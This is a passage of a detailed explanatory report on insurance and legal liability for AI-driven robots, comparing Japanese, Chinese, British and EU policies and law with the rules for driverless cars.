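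The Act fits AI-controlled robots imperfectly. The injured person has to prove the defect, which is hard when no programmer specified the movement that caused the injury. The maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The Act covers movable goods but not software on its own, and only defects that existed when the maker handed the product over. Someone injured because of a faulty update a year later may have to prove negligence instead.

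Suppose a restaurant's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who loses ¥3 million in medical costs and wages. If the staff had ignored a warning that the front sensor was failing, the restaurant was negligent, and its liability insurance pays the ¥3 million, less any excess. If the sensor had a hidden defect that the staff could not have noticed, the restaurant probably owes nothing, so its insurance would pay nothing and the pedestrian would have to claim from the robot's maker. If the restaurant and the maker were both at fault, the pedestrian can usually claim the full amount from the restaurant, whose insurer can then ask the maker for a share.

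In the case of the hidden defect, the restaurant is not liable, but its neighbour is injured and its reputation suffers. Aioi Nissay Dowa's clause for victims is meant for this situation. When a defect or a hacker causes an accident and the business is not liable, the insurer reimburses the treatment or repair costs that the business has paid for the victim. Aioi Nissay Dowa presented the clause as a way to help victims sooner when responsibility is unclear. Objective facts, such as the findings of a police investigation, must confirm the defect or the hacking, but the insurer can decide for itself, based on the law and past cases, that the business would not be liable.

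Tokio Marine & Nichido had used a similar idea for cars. By 2018, according to Woven by Toyota (2018), it had become the first in its industry to sell an addition to motor insurance that paid victims of automated-driving accidents promptly, before anyone had settled whether the driver or the vehicle was responsible. Perhaps the most useful question a buyer could ask is whether the 2026 robot policy includes such a clause, since the maker may be liable for a malfunction and the user may not. Without the clause, some victims of malfunctions could go unpaid, even though the policy is advertised for malfunctions.

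The government's robot strategy lists the division of responsibility in operation among the unresolved problems that hinder wider use. The government plans a safety certification scheme and would link subsidies to certification. Certification might also help businesses in court, because it would be harder to argue that a business was negligent if it had bought a certified robot and followed the instructions.

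### What the new policy may have kept

The table compares the two plans of 2023 with what is known of the new policy.

| | Tokio Marine & Nichido, delivery robots, 2023 | Aioi Nissay Dowa and ZMP, 2023 | Tokio Marine & Nichido, physical AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Remotely operated delivery robots | ZMP's self-driving robots | Physical AI robots that move by themselves |
| Damage to the robot | Covered, including theft | Covered, including theft and transport for repair | Repairs covered; theft unknown |
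| Harm to others | Covered if the operator is liable | Covered if the operator is liable | Covered after a malfunction |
| Victims' costs if the operator is not liable | Not listed | Covered after a defect or hacking | Unknown |
| Goods on board | Covered | Optional | Unknown |
| Cyberattack | Investigation costs | Optional | Unknown |
| Advice on preventing accidents | Offered | Offered | Unknown |

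The new policy covers a wider range of machines, but its known benefits are narrower. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a factory whose robot inspects pipes has no use for parcel cover, and the insurer may well have made it optional. The two benefits that 이 describes, repairs and compensation, also make up the drone insurance that Tokio Marine & Nichido was selling in 2026. Under that insurance, a drone company holds one master contract and invites drone owners to join it. A robot maker or leasing company could do the same for its customers, though nothing published shows that the robot policy works this way.

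An older drone policy had a benefit that could be more valuable. Olano's *Tokio Marine to cover drone tests* describes a policy for companies testing commercial drone services. If a test revealed a defect in one model, the insurer would pay to repair the company's entire fleet. The policy also covered the cost of investigating an accident and holding a news conference about it. Suppose a hotel chain has 40 identical robots and finds a weak knee joint that costs ¥200,000 to fix. Ordinary repair cover might pay ¥200,000 for the one robot that fell. Fleet cover like the drone policy's would pay ¥8 million to fix all 40, and perhaps prevent several injuries. Such cover would be expensive to provide, which may be why the insurer offered it for trials.

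Tokio Marine's rival MS&AD Insurance Group (2026) has gone further with prevention. In September 2026 it announced that it would join a self-driving trial in Toyota City, where it would assess the risks before each journey, monitor the vehicle remotely during it and evaluate the driving afterwards. Tokio Marine & Nichido's three stages of 2023 did not cover the time between the operating plan and the accident. Monitoring could be more useful for a robot than for a car, because an operator who sees a humanoid start to limp can stop it before it falls.

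A buyer would also need the contract to see how the policy treats hacking. News On Japan's *Physical AI Brings New Promise but Raises Hacking Risks* describes a demonstration in which an attack made a dog-shaped robot suddenly fall over. Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* reports that some Chinese policies for businesses expressly cover cybersecurity incidents. Tokio Marine & Nichido's 2023 package covered the cost of investigating how a hacker got in, but its presentation didn't specify whether damage would count as accidental if a hacker steered a robot into a wall.

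It is also unclear who counts as "someone else". Japanese liability policies normally exclude a company's own employees when they are hurt at work, because the state's accident compensation scheme pays them first and employers can buy separate insurance for anything beyond that. If this policy does the same, it would exclude nearly everyone who works close to the robot in a warehouse or factory.

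## China's humanoid robot policies since 2025

Chinese insurers were selling cover for humanoid robots about a year before Tokio Marine's two launches. Three of the largest, Ping An, China Pacific Insurance (CPIC) and PICC, had launched robot policies by November 2025. CPIC has also published its contract wording, so readers can check how at least one policy deals with theft, hacking and injured employees. It is still unclear how the British and Japanese policies deal with them.

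### CPIC's Ningbo policy

CPIC's branch in Ningbo, a manufacturing city south of Shanghai, developed the policy. (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025) relays a press release of 15 October 2025 that described it as China's first insurance designed specifically for the commercial use of humanoids. The policy would cover production, sale, leasing and use, and businesses could buy it by the day, week or month.

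The claim that CPIC was first depends on the words "specifically" and "commercial". CPIC was probably not the first Chinese insurer to cover a humanoid, because PICC had already provided insurance for the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. CPIC may well have been the first to offer a standing product with "humanoid" in its name, but Yicai Global dates the three insurers' robot products only to "since September" and doesn't say whose came first.

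Madhok, an analyst at the broker WTW's research network, writes that CPIC launched "Ji Zhi Bao" in 2025 to cover humanoids from production to deployment. This is the Ningbo product under another name. *人形机器人也有保险了!* (冯超男, 2025) attributes 机智保, the Chinese for Ji Zhi Bao, to the Ningbo branch and lists the same four stages and the same daily, weekly and monthly terms. The name is a pun because *jizhi* means quick-witted and its two characters also appear in the words for "robot" and "intelligence".

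The product seems to be several contracts sold under one brand. Some are riders, which a customer can add only to a main policy.

| Contract | Buyer | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy, part one | Owner, manager or user | Damage to the robot from natural disasters and accidents such as fire |
| Main policy, part two | Owner, manager or user | Damage to the robot from faults, operators' mistakes, electrical causes and other sudden accidents in operation |
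| Liability rider | Owner, manager or user | Compensation and legal costs when the robot harms others |
| Surrounding property rider | Owner, manager or user | Damage to the buyer's own property near the robot |
| Maker's liability policy | Maker of robots or parts | Compensation when a defect harms others |
| Maker's repair rider | Maker of robots or parts | Repair, replacement or return of a defective robot after an accident |

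The main policy is 中国太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2026). Its registration number appears to contain the date 19 November 2025, five weeks after the launch, so the first customers may have signed a different version. Any changes were perhaps small, since a version of the liability rider without the "2025" label contains the same basic promise to pay.

The policy defines humanoids broadly, including half-bodied, wheeled and collaborative robots that can perceive, reason and decide, as well as robots with human form and functions. The D1 that carried dishes in Nagoya would presumably qualify. CPIC aimed the product at companies, but any owner can take out the policy. On paper, a family in Ningbo could have insured its robot a year before Adrian Flux offered the same to families in Britain.

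### What the two own-damage parts cover

The main policy has two parts, which a customer can buy separately or together. The first resembles ordinary property insurance. It pays for damage from typhoons, floods, fires, explosions and other sudden accidents, but not for damage that occurs without an outside force or results from an operator's mistake. It also excludes theft and the cost of restoring data or software.

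Part two resembles the machinery breakdown insurance that factories buy, though a walking robot needs it more than a factory machine does. It covers faults in design, manufacture or materials, operators' errors and inexperience, short circuits, and any other sudden accident that the contract doesn't exclude. It doesn't cover wear and tear, or anything that the supplier or maker has to pay for by law or contract, so the cover for design faults matters most once the maker's warranty has run out.

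The two parts also pay different amounts for a destroyed robot. Suppose a robot cost 200,000 yuan new and is worth 120,000 yuan a year later. If a fire destroys it, part one can pay up to the price of a new one. If an operator walks it off a loading dock, part two pays only the 120,000 yuan it was worth before the fall, although the owner has to insure it for the full 200,000 yuan. Under both parts, each repair payment also reduces the sum insured for the rest of the year unless the owner pays to restore the cover, so a robot that falls often could use up much of its cover partway through the year.

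Under part one, CPIC pays nothing if the customer takes the robot apart, modifies it or tampers with its program logic without permission. Universities and software firms often buy humanoids to reprogram them, so this exclusion could leave them without cover unless CPIC agrees in writing to what they may change.

The wording does not mention hacking. If a hacker made the robot fall, the owner could rely on part two's clause for other sudden accidents, since neither that part nor the general exclusions exclude cyberattacks or faulty updates. The owner would be better protected than under Adrian Flux's ordinary home policy, which has a broad software exclusion. Theft would be harder to claim for under part two because, although that part has no theft exclusion, CPIC could reasonably argue that a stolen robot has not had an accident in operation.

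### Harm to people and property nearby

Liability cover comes from a rider, 中国太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加第三者责任保险条款* (2026). It pays what the insured legally owes after an accident that happens while the insured, or someone with the insured's permission, is using the robot. That condition makes hacking a problem again, because if an intruder steered the robot into a passer-by, CPIC could argue that no permitted person was using it.

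The rider defines a third party as anyone harmed other than the insured. A company that buys it could therefore argue that its own warehouse staff count as third parties, though Japanese liability policies normally exclude employees. That argument is stronger because CPIC's policy for makers expressly excludes the maker's employees, while the rider has no such clause. The company may still gain little in practice, because the rider pays only what the employer legally owes, and the state's work injury scheme covers part of the cost of most workplace accidents.

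The rider also doesn't pay for mental distress, lost data, or harm done while the robot is in a repair shop, a competition, a test or a training session. It therefore doesn't cover a bystander whom the robot hits during a test. Madhok describes Ji Zhi Bao as covering short-term testing risks, which can be true of damage to the robot itself.

Customers need another rider, 中国太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加周边财产损失保险条款* (2026), to cover damage to their own surroundings. It covers only property that is near the robot and directly connected with its operation. A charging station or a workbench should count, but a television in the same room probably would not. The rider therefore does not contradict TMHCCI and Adrian Flux's claim to be first in the world to protect the home along with the robot, although insuring the robot's surroundings was not new.

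Suppose a rental company has both parts and both riders, and its robot is dancing at the opening of a shopping centre when the operator sends the wrong command and the robot falls off the stage. Suppose also that repairs cost 40,000 yuan for the robot's arm and 6,000 yuan for the company's control desk, and that the company owes a spectator 15,000 yuan. Part two covers the arm, the liability rider covers the spectator, and the surrounding property rider probably covers the desk. If it does, the company recovers 61,000 yuan, less any excess. With only part one and the liability rider, it would recover 15,000 yuan, because part one excludes operators' mistakes. If the same fall happened at a robot dance contest, the liability rider would pay nothing.

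### The maker's side

Makers of robots or parts can buy a separate contract for production and sale, 中国太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用责任保险条款* (2026). It pays when a defect leads to an accident that injures anyone, including the robot's user, or damages their property. It excludes accidents that the user causes by installing, operating or altering the robot wrongly. If the user has CPIC's liability rider, the two contracts together cover most possible causes, and because CPIC issues both, it has less reason to dispute which one applies.

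The maker's contract doesn't pay for a recall. The repair rider pays to repair, replace or take back a defective robot only if the defect has already damaged that robot in an accident. The maker must pay to fix the same defect in robots that haven't had an accident. Tokio Marine's older policy for drone tests, by contrast, covered the whole fleet.

CPIC has since insured single components. In September 2026 its Beijing branch gave a bionics company a policy for a dexterous robot hand, which 青岛新闻网's *中国太保产险首发具身智能机器人关键零部件保险* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in China. The policy covers accidents, design and material defects, and operator error, whether the hand is in use or in storage. It also covers harm to third parties. Insuring a hand separately makes sense because it has many small moving parts and touches everything the robot handles.

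### What a short policy costs

CPIC sets the maker's premium as a percentage of the robot's sale price, but the wording doesn't give that percentage or an annual rate for the main policy. For periods shorter than a year, each of the first eight months costs 10 percent of the annual premium, and each month after that costs 5 percent.

The only published Chinese premium this can be applied to comes from Hubei, where an incubator paid about 5,000 yuan per robot for a year. If CPIC charged the same annual premium, one month would cost 500 yuan and nine months would cost 4,250 yuan. A company that bought twelve separate months would pay 6,000 yuan, a fifth more than for a one-year policy.

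The scale is hard to reconcile with the promise of daily cover because it counts any part of a month as a whole month. One day of cover would cost 500 yuan, the same as thirty days, whereas one day's share of the annual premium would be about 14 yuan. CPIC can agree other terms with a customer, and presumably does for daily policies. But a business that wants to insure a robot for one wedding should ask for the daily price before assuming it is low.

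zhangxinyue (2025), in *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots*, quotes a complaint from the other direction. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, argues that premiums are too low because insurers take too little account of how often a robot is used. Wang would prefer premiums that change with use. Short policies are a crude step towards that, since a robot that stays in its crate all winter needn't be insured against falling over.

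### Ping An

Ping An offers separate cover for robot research and development, production, and operation. The cover for developers includes help with data rules, such as legal services for sending data abroad, which matters to a company whose robots connect to the cloud.

In January 2026, Ping An was testing a policy for leased robots. (Re)in Asia's *Ping An pilots ‘insurance + leasing’ cover for embodied robots in China* (2026) lists four elements: damage to the hardware, harm to third parties, liability for product quality, and liability for leaked information. "Embodied" robots are roughly what the Japanese policy calls physical AI. Cover for leaked information is relevant to leased humanoids because they may record several customers' offices. It is also unusual. Wang Peng told zhangxinyue that most liability policies leave out privacy leaks, and CPIC's liability rider excludes both lost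 data and mental distress.

Ping An builds its policies from basic and optional modules so that it can change the cover as robots change. 薛瑾 (2026) reports in the China Securities Journal article *人形机器人“上保险”护航具身智能走出实验室* that the insurer's contracts also provide for regular reviews of the price against actual losses. These reviews make it less risky for Ping An to start selling before it has much data. Customers share the risk that the first price is wrong, and will presumably pay more if robots break more often than expected.

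### PICC

PICC combines own-damage and liability cover. The own-damage part covers typhoons, collisions and falls. It also covers system crashes caused by cyberattacks or faulty algorithms, which zhangxinyue calls a first for Chinese robot insurance. The liability part applies, for example, when a delivery robot hits a pedestrian or a surgical robot injures a patient.

The cyber cover may be narrower than it sounds. According to zhangxinyue, PICC excludes losses from "intentional malicious manipulation", a phrase that describes most hacking. The exclusion may apply only to customers and their staff, which would leave attacks by outsiders covered. If it applies to everyone, it removes most of what the cyber cover appears to provide. CPIC, by contrast, is said to insure "abnormal operation", probably a loose translation of the operating accidents in part two of its policy.

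In November 2025, PICC's Suzhou branch issued a liability policy, mainly for accidents with delivery robots, with a limit of 1 million yuan, twice the limit in Hubei. PICC told 薛瑾 that it also insures the first few hundred humanoids of a rental platform in the Yangtze Delta, the region around Shanghai, for repairs of up to nearly 400,000 yuan (more than $55,000) per robot. That policy pays if a collision wrecks the robot or if part of its drive mechanism snaps, a kind of breakdown that Adrian Flux's home policy excludes.

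PICC also insures companies before production, covering the costs they lose when an early proof of concept or a pilot test fails. China Life's property insurer began selling similar insurance in Shanghai in August 2026. 中华网's *中国人寿财险上海市分公司成功推出“中试保险”* (2026) lists five robotics companies among the first customers, including the humanoid maker Fourier. These policies cover a development budget more than a machine, and neither Tokio Marine launch is known to include anything like them.

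### Why rental and performance came first

Someone who hires a humanoid for a day has had little practice with it and will usually put it in front of a crowd. The owner isn't always there, and one bad fall can cost more than the robot earns in weeks. Yicai Global quotes a manager who had one robot break its leg while dancing and another bump into a person while walking. Either accident could leave the hirer and the owner arguing over the deposit, and a policy that covers operators' mistakes avoids most of that dispute.

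Rental companies are also convenient customers for an insurer. One contract with a platform covers hundreds of machines, and the platform already records where each one goes and what it costs to repair. A family with one robot would need its own quotation and could not provide such records.

Later insurance products have responded to the same demand. 众安保险's *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), from the online insurer ZhongAn, covers robots including those used for performances, household cleaning and companionship. It pays for damage from collisions, falls and mistakes by anyone the insured has authorised to use the robot, which suits a rental business. The insured must be a legally established organisation, so a company that rents out home robots could buy the cover, but a family renting one apparently could not.

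In September 2026, PICC's Beijing branch joined JD Allianz and Sunshine in a pool, in which several insurers share each risk. *人保财险北京市分公司牵头落地北京智能机器人共保体全市首单* (阿尔法工场, 2026) reports that the pool's first policy covers a batch of wheeled robots owned by a leasing company. The policy pays for repairs and replacements after the maker's warranty ends. Precision parts wear out quickly and are expensive to replace, so a leasing company can expect to make many such claims, and a single insurer might hesitate to cover them all. City authorities guided the creation of both the pool and the Shanghai pilot-test policy, but neither announcement mentions a public subsidy for premiums.

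CPIC's liability rider excludes competitions, so they are a separate market. PICC wrote a special package for the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which ended on 26 August 2026. It covered the robots, third parties, injuries to people and network security. PICC also kept a team at the venue to inspect damage.

Exports also create demand for insurance. The founder of Deyi Robotics told Yicai Global that customers in Europe and Australia insist on insurance before they will use its robots. Such a company needs a policy to sell to these customers, regardless of how likely it thinks an accident is.

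### What the insurers lack

The most frequent complaint is the shortage of data. 薛瑾 describes the claims history as almost blank, and gives no totals for policies sold or claims paid. Wang Guojun, a professor of insurance in Beijing, says in *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* that insurers don't know how often accidents happen, how large the losses are or what repairs should cost. Buyers lack the same data, so they can't judge whether a premium is fair, which helps to explain why few had bought cover by the end of 2025.

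The lack of technical standards makes claims harder to settle. If a robot arm's sensor fails, the cause could be the operator or the algorithm, and zhangxinyue reports that an insurer often can't tell which without access to the robot's internal data. CPIC asks claimants for control records or other data that explain the accident. A rental company may not have this data if the maker stores it on its own servers, and CPIC doesn't have to pay for losses it can't verify.

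Some local groups have tried to settle who is responsible by contract. In Hangzhou's Binjiang district, an industry alliance drew up standard agreements between insurers and robot companies that make manufacturers responsible for technical defects and users responsible for improper operation. This division is clear once the cause of an accident is known, but it doesn't help much in cases like the faulty sensor.

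Asia Insurance Review's *China's insurance association plans to introduce model clauses for humanoid robot insurance* (2026) reported in March that the Insurance Association of China would promote model clauses, which would give policies common wording nationwide. (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) linked the plan to fast-changing technology, scarce loss records and disputes over fault.

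Under rules in force since 1 November 2026, property insurers should in principle use a model clause where one exists. Later that month, 央广网's *智能网联新能源车险示范条款“过审”* (2026) reported that the association had approved five sets of model clauses. It named only the set for smart electric cars, so it is unclear whether any of the other four covers humanoids. If one does, CPIC and PICC may have to treat hacking the same way. Their claims records would also be easier to combine, because both companies would count the same kinds of accident.

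## Who pays when a robot injures someone, compared with driverless cars

A guest injured by a household robot can collect from the owner's liability insurer only if the owner is legally responsible, and under English law the owner often won't be. Owners are generally liable for their own carelessness and manufacturers for defects in their products, but a bad decision by a robot's AI may be neither. Driverless cars raised the same problem a decade earlier, and Parliament responded by requiring the car's insurer to pay the victim first.

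Suppose a robot is bringing a pan of soup to the dinner table and spills it over a guest, whose burns justify £20,000 in compensation (an invented sum). The spill could have one of three causes:

1. The owner told the robot to carry a full, boiling pan through a crowded hallway, although the manual warns against this.
2. A badly cast joint in the robot's wrist snapped.
3. Nothing broke and the owner followed the manual, but the robot's AI expected the guest to step left. The guest stepped right and they collided.

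### When the owner is careless

The guest's main claim against the owner is for negligence. The guest has to show that the owner owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Few cases about AI have reached the English courts, so the best guide to how judges might rule is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the final version to 7 July 2026. The statement doesn't bind any court, but Whittaker, who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable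 if AI goes wrong?* that judges and lawyers have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

Liability is easiest to decide when the owner gave the robot a careless instruction. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the taskforce's view that careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A burn is a foreseeable result of sending boiling soup through a crowd, so the owner owes £20,000 and the liability insurer pays it. If the guest had been dancing backwards down the hallway, a court might find the guest a quarter to blame and reduce the award to £15,000.

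The owner can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot chose its own route. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. An adult who hands a small child a boiling pan is responsible for what happens, even if the child decides to run with it.

If a robot injures someone because its wrist snaps, the owner probably owes nothing, because a reasonable person wouldn't check inside a robot's joints. That would change if the wrist had been clicking for a week and the owner had kept using the robot.

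It is harder to determine who pays for the misjudged step. If a family's butler carelessly scalds a guest, the family has to pay, because employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. This vicarious liability requires a person who has done something wrong. An AI is not a legal person, so the taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. To claim against the owner, a guest scalded by a robot would have to show that the owner was careless, for example by ignoring two earlier collisions or a safety update.

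Remote control means that the guest's claim can, oddly, depend on whether a person or the AI was moving the robot. If a 1X employee was steering NEO through an unfamiliar chore and carelessly hit the guest, 1X would be vicariously liable. If the robot's AI made the same movement, the guest would have no such claim, and perhaps only 1X's records could show which of them was in control.

The guest could also accuse the developer of negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But Mandagere notes that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. The court would probably look at the data the developer used to train the system and how it tested the results.

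The guest would also have trouble proving the claim. But if the developer should have recorded what the robot's cameras saw and didn't, the court may give the guest the benefit of the doubt on that point. An expert could fill gaps in the evidence with experiments, perhaps by running the same software a few hundred times in a copy of the dining room.

### The occupier's duty to visitors

The guest may also have a claim under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957. The occupier, meaning whoever controls the home, must take reasonable care to keep visitors reasonably safe while they use it for the purpose of their visit, and must expect children to be less careful than adults. The occupier is normally the family living there, even if a landlord owns the house and a leasing company owns the robot.

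The Act is of limited use after a robot accident. It mainly covers dangers from the state of the premises, so it applies more clearly to a switched-off robot lying across a dark landing than to one that walks into somebody. The courts tend to deal with harm from activities under ordinary negligence. Either way, the owner has to take reasonable care but doesn't have to guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

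The careless instruction therefore also breaches this duty, but the snapped wrist and the misjudged step probably don't. If a technician had repaired the wrist badly the week before, the household usually wouldn't be liable as long as it had chosen the technician sensibly. A family that leaves a robot to carry hot drinks around visiting toddlers is more likely to be liable than one that does so around adults.

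### When the maker pays without being negligent

Like Japan's Product Liability Act, Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it wasn't negligent. The injured person can claim from the manufacturer, a company that sells the product under its own brand, or a business that imported it into the UK to sell. The seller also becomes liable if it is asked to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, and doesn't do so within a reasonable time.

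If a British shop imports a robot from China, an injured guest can sue the shop. If the owner orders the robot directly from the factory for personal use, there may be no importer, and the guest may have to sue a company in Shenzhen or Hangzhou.

A product has a defect if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers how the maker marketed the product, what warnings came with it, what people could be expected to do with it, and when it was supplied.

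A wrist that snaps under the weight of a soup pan falls below that standard, so the maker or importer owes the guest £20,000. The owner's children could also claim against the maker or importer, although household liability cover normally excludes them. The Act also covers damage of more than £275 to private property, but not damage to the robot itself.

If a careless instruction led to the injury, a printed warning would help the maker avoid liability, but it would help less if the maker's advertisements showed the robot serving soup at a party.

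The Act defines a product as "goods or electricity", including components, and Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that this covers AI built into a physical product such as a robot. The harder question in a claim over the misjudged step is whether one bad decision amounts to a defect. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026) that the usual test was designed for products with fixed conditions, whereas AI products show "behavior". The law can measure a person's behaviour against that of a reasonable person, but it has no such standard for a product.

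Suppose this model of robot spills a hot dish once in 50,000 trips and a human waiter does once in 20,000. The maker would argue that the robot is safer than the people it replaces. The guest would answer that any attentive waiter could have avoided this collision, and that the public is entitled to expect the same from a machine sold to serve dinner. The guest's case would be stronger if rival robots spilled only once in 200,000 trips. The Act doesn't specify which comparison a court should use.

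Even if the court finds a defect, the maker has several defences. The two most relevant, which are close to those in Japan, are that the defect didn't exist at the time of supply and that scientific knowledge was too limited for a maker to discover it. The High Court read the second narrowly in 2001, when it refused the defence to suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew of the risk, even though they had no way to detect the infection in a particular bag. Robot makers know that AI misjudges things, so a court might refuse them the defence for the misjudged step. The right to claim under the Act also ends ten years after supply.

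The timing defence is more useful to a robot maker, because it may defeat a claim over a faulty update installed after the sale. The guest could argue that the update is itself a defective product, but a download is probably neither goods nor electricity. That would leave the guest with a negligence claim. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* suggests that supplying updates may help show that a developer owes a duty of care, though the guest would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

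| Cause of the burn | Owner's liability | Maker's liability under the 1987 Act | Likely source of the £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless instruction | Liable | Unlikely, given the warning | The owner's liability insurer |
| Snapped wrist | Not liable, unless there were signs of trouble | Liable | The maker or importer |
| Misjudged step | Usually not liable | Liable if the decision counts as a defect | The maker, or nobody |

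### Reform in Britain

The 1987 Act may change. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). The Commission published a consultation paper on 8 October 2026 and will take responses until 14 January 2027.

The proposals listed in the Law Commission's *Product liability* would help the burned guest. The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, and a download would count as supply, so the maker could no longer argue that an update falls outside the Act. If the evidence is exceptionally difficult, a court could presume a defect unless the maker disproved it. Online marketplaces and companies that store and ship goods for others could also be liable, which might give the guest someone to sue if the owner had ordered the robot from abroad.

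The Commission would keep the existing defences, adapted for digital products. The ten-year limit would restart after a producer substantially modified the product, and would rise to 25 years for harm that stays hidden.

These proposals are provisional. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. If humanoids reach British homes in 2027, a guest burned by one will almost certainly have to rely on the Act as it stands.

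In the October 2026 Budget, the UK government committed to a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The government had not decided whether this might mean a right to compensation, duties on software companies, or both.

### The new rules in the European Union

The EU has already made many of the changes that the Law Commission is considering. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or as a download. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work. If a robot can't find its way without AI that runs on the maker's servers, a fault on those servers can make the robot defective.

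A maker remains responsible for software under its control after the sale. If its own update introduces a fault, it can't rely on the robot having been safe when it left the factory. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update the robot needed to stay safe. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, so a maker whose robot learns dangerous behaviour in a customer's home has a weaker defence than under the British Act.

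The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

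If the robot misjudged a step and walked into the guest, the guest could demand its records and argue that walking into someone is an obvious malfunction. That claim looks considerably stronger than it would in England, but it isn't certain to succeed. The maker could reply that people often bump into each other, and that a robot that occasionally does the same is working as the public should expect.

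The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law, as Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* notes. The date applies to each individual robot, not the model, so two identical humanoids in the same Dublin hotel could fall under different rules if one was placed on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will normally have to keep applying the old national law in claims against private companies.

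The directive doesn't require anyone to buy insurance. A victim with a perfect claim against a bankrupt robot maker may still receive nothing.

### Adrian Flux's driverless car policy of 2016

Adrian Flux launched its driverless car policy on 7 June 2016, according to Engadget's *The UK gets its first driverless car insurer* (2016). Cars on sale then could brake or park by themselves, but none could drive itself everywhere. The policy was a fairly ordinary motor policy with extra cover, which Adrian Flux's *Driverless Car Insurance* still lists:

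- loss or damage from hacking or attempted hacking;
- updates and security patches that the owner has not installed within 24 hours of hearing about them;
- satellite failures that affect navigation;
- failures of the manufacturer's software or other authorised software;
- loss or damage when the driver could have taken over to avoid an accident after a failure, but didn't.

*UK's first driverless car insurance policy launched* reported that an owner who had missed an update would have to pay a larger excess. A robot insurer could copy this sensible compromise, which gives owners a reason to install updates without removing all cover from someone who was on holiday when the notice arrived.

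The cover for software failures contrasts sharply with the broad cyber exclusion in the home policy that the same broker was selling four years later.

The 2016 policy had gaps too. Tellus Venture Associates' *Driverless car insurance offered, vague exclusions* pointed out that it defined "car" but not "driverless". The policy also required the driver to be able to take control at any point, which Wired-Gov's *Driverless Car Insurance Becomes a Reality* (2016) took to mean that a driver who was asleep or drunk would be at fault. A robot owner can't be expected to stand ready in the same way, because the purpose of buying the robot is to have it do chores such as the washing-up unsupervised.

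A voluntary policy protects only people who deal with a policyholder. Wired-Gov noted that Adrian Flux had followed the principles of a planned transport bill that would extend compulsory motor insurance to accidents where the car was at fault.

### How the insurer came to pay first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 turned that plan into law. Its liability rules, in Part 1, came into force in England, Wales and Scotland on 21 April 2021, according to Goudkamp's chapter on the Act. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim doesn't have to show that the owner was careless or that the car had a defect.

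Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and causes £20,000 of injuries. The car's insurer pays the cyclist that amount. If the insurer can then prove that a faulty sensor caused the crash, it can recover the money from the manufacturer. If nobody was legally at fault, or the insurer can't prove who was, the insurer bears the loss. The Act doesn't make it any easier to work out why an AI went wrong, but the cyclist no longer loses out when nobody can.

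The insurer also has to compensate people injured inside the car, including the owner. The Act doesn't cover damage to the car itself, which still falls under own-damage cover. If the law allows an automated vehicle on the road without insurance, as it does for some public bodies' vehicles, the owner pays instead of an insurer.

An insurer can't use the small print to avoid this liability, apart from two exceptions for software. A policy may exclude or limit the insurer's liability to an insured person if the accident results from:

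- software alterations that the insured person made, or knew about, and that the policy prohibits;
- a failure to install safety-critical updates that the insured person knew, or ought to have known, were safety-critical.

The cyclist is still paid when these exceptions apply. If the owner had ignored a critical update, the insurer would pay the cyclist £20,000 and could then recover it from the owner. The owner's own claim for a broken arm might fail.

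An injured person's carelessness can still reduce or rule out a payout. A court can reduce the award to a cyclist who rode through a red light, for example. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person let it drive itself when this wasn't appropriate.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer-pays-first rule but changes which vehicles it covers. Under the 2018 Act, the rule applies to vehicles listed by the transport secretary. Under the 2024 Act, it will apply to vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, each with a company answerable for how it drives. In June 2025 the government said it expected the whole system to take effect in the second half of 2027. The rule has therefore had little practical testing, and it is too early to claim that it has worked well.

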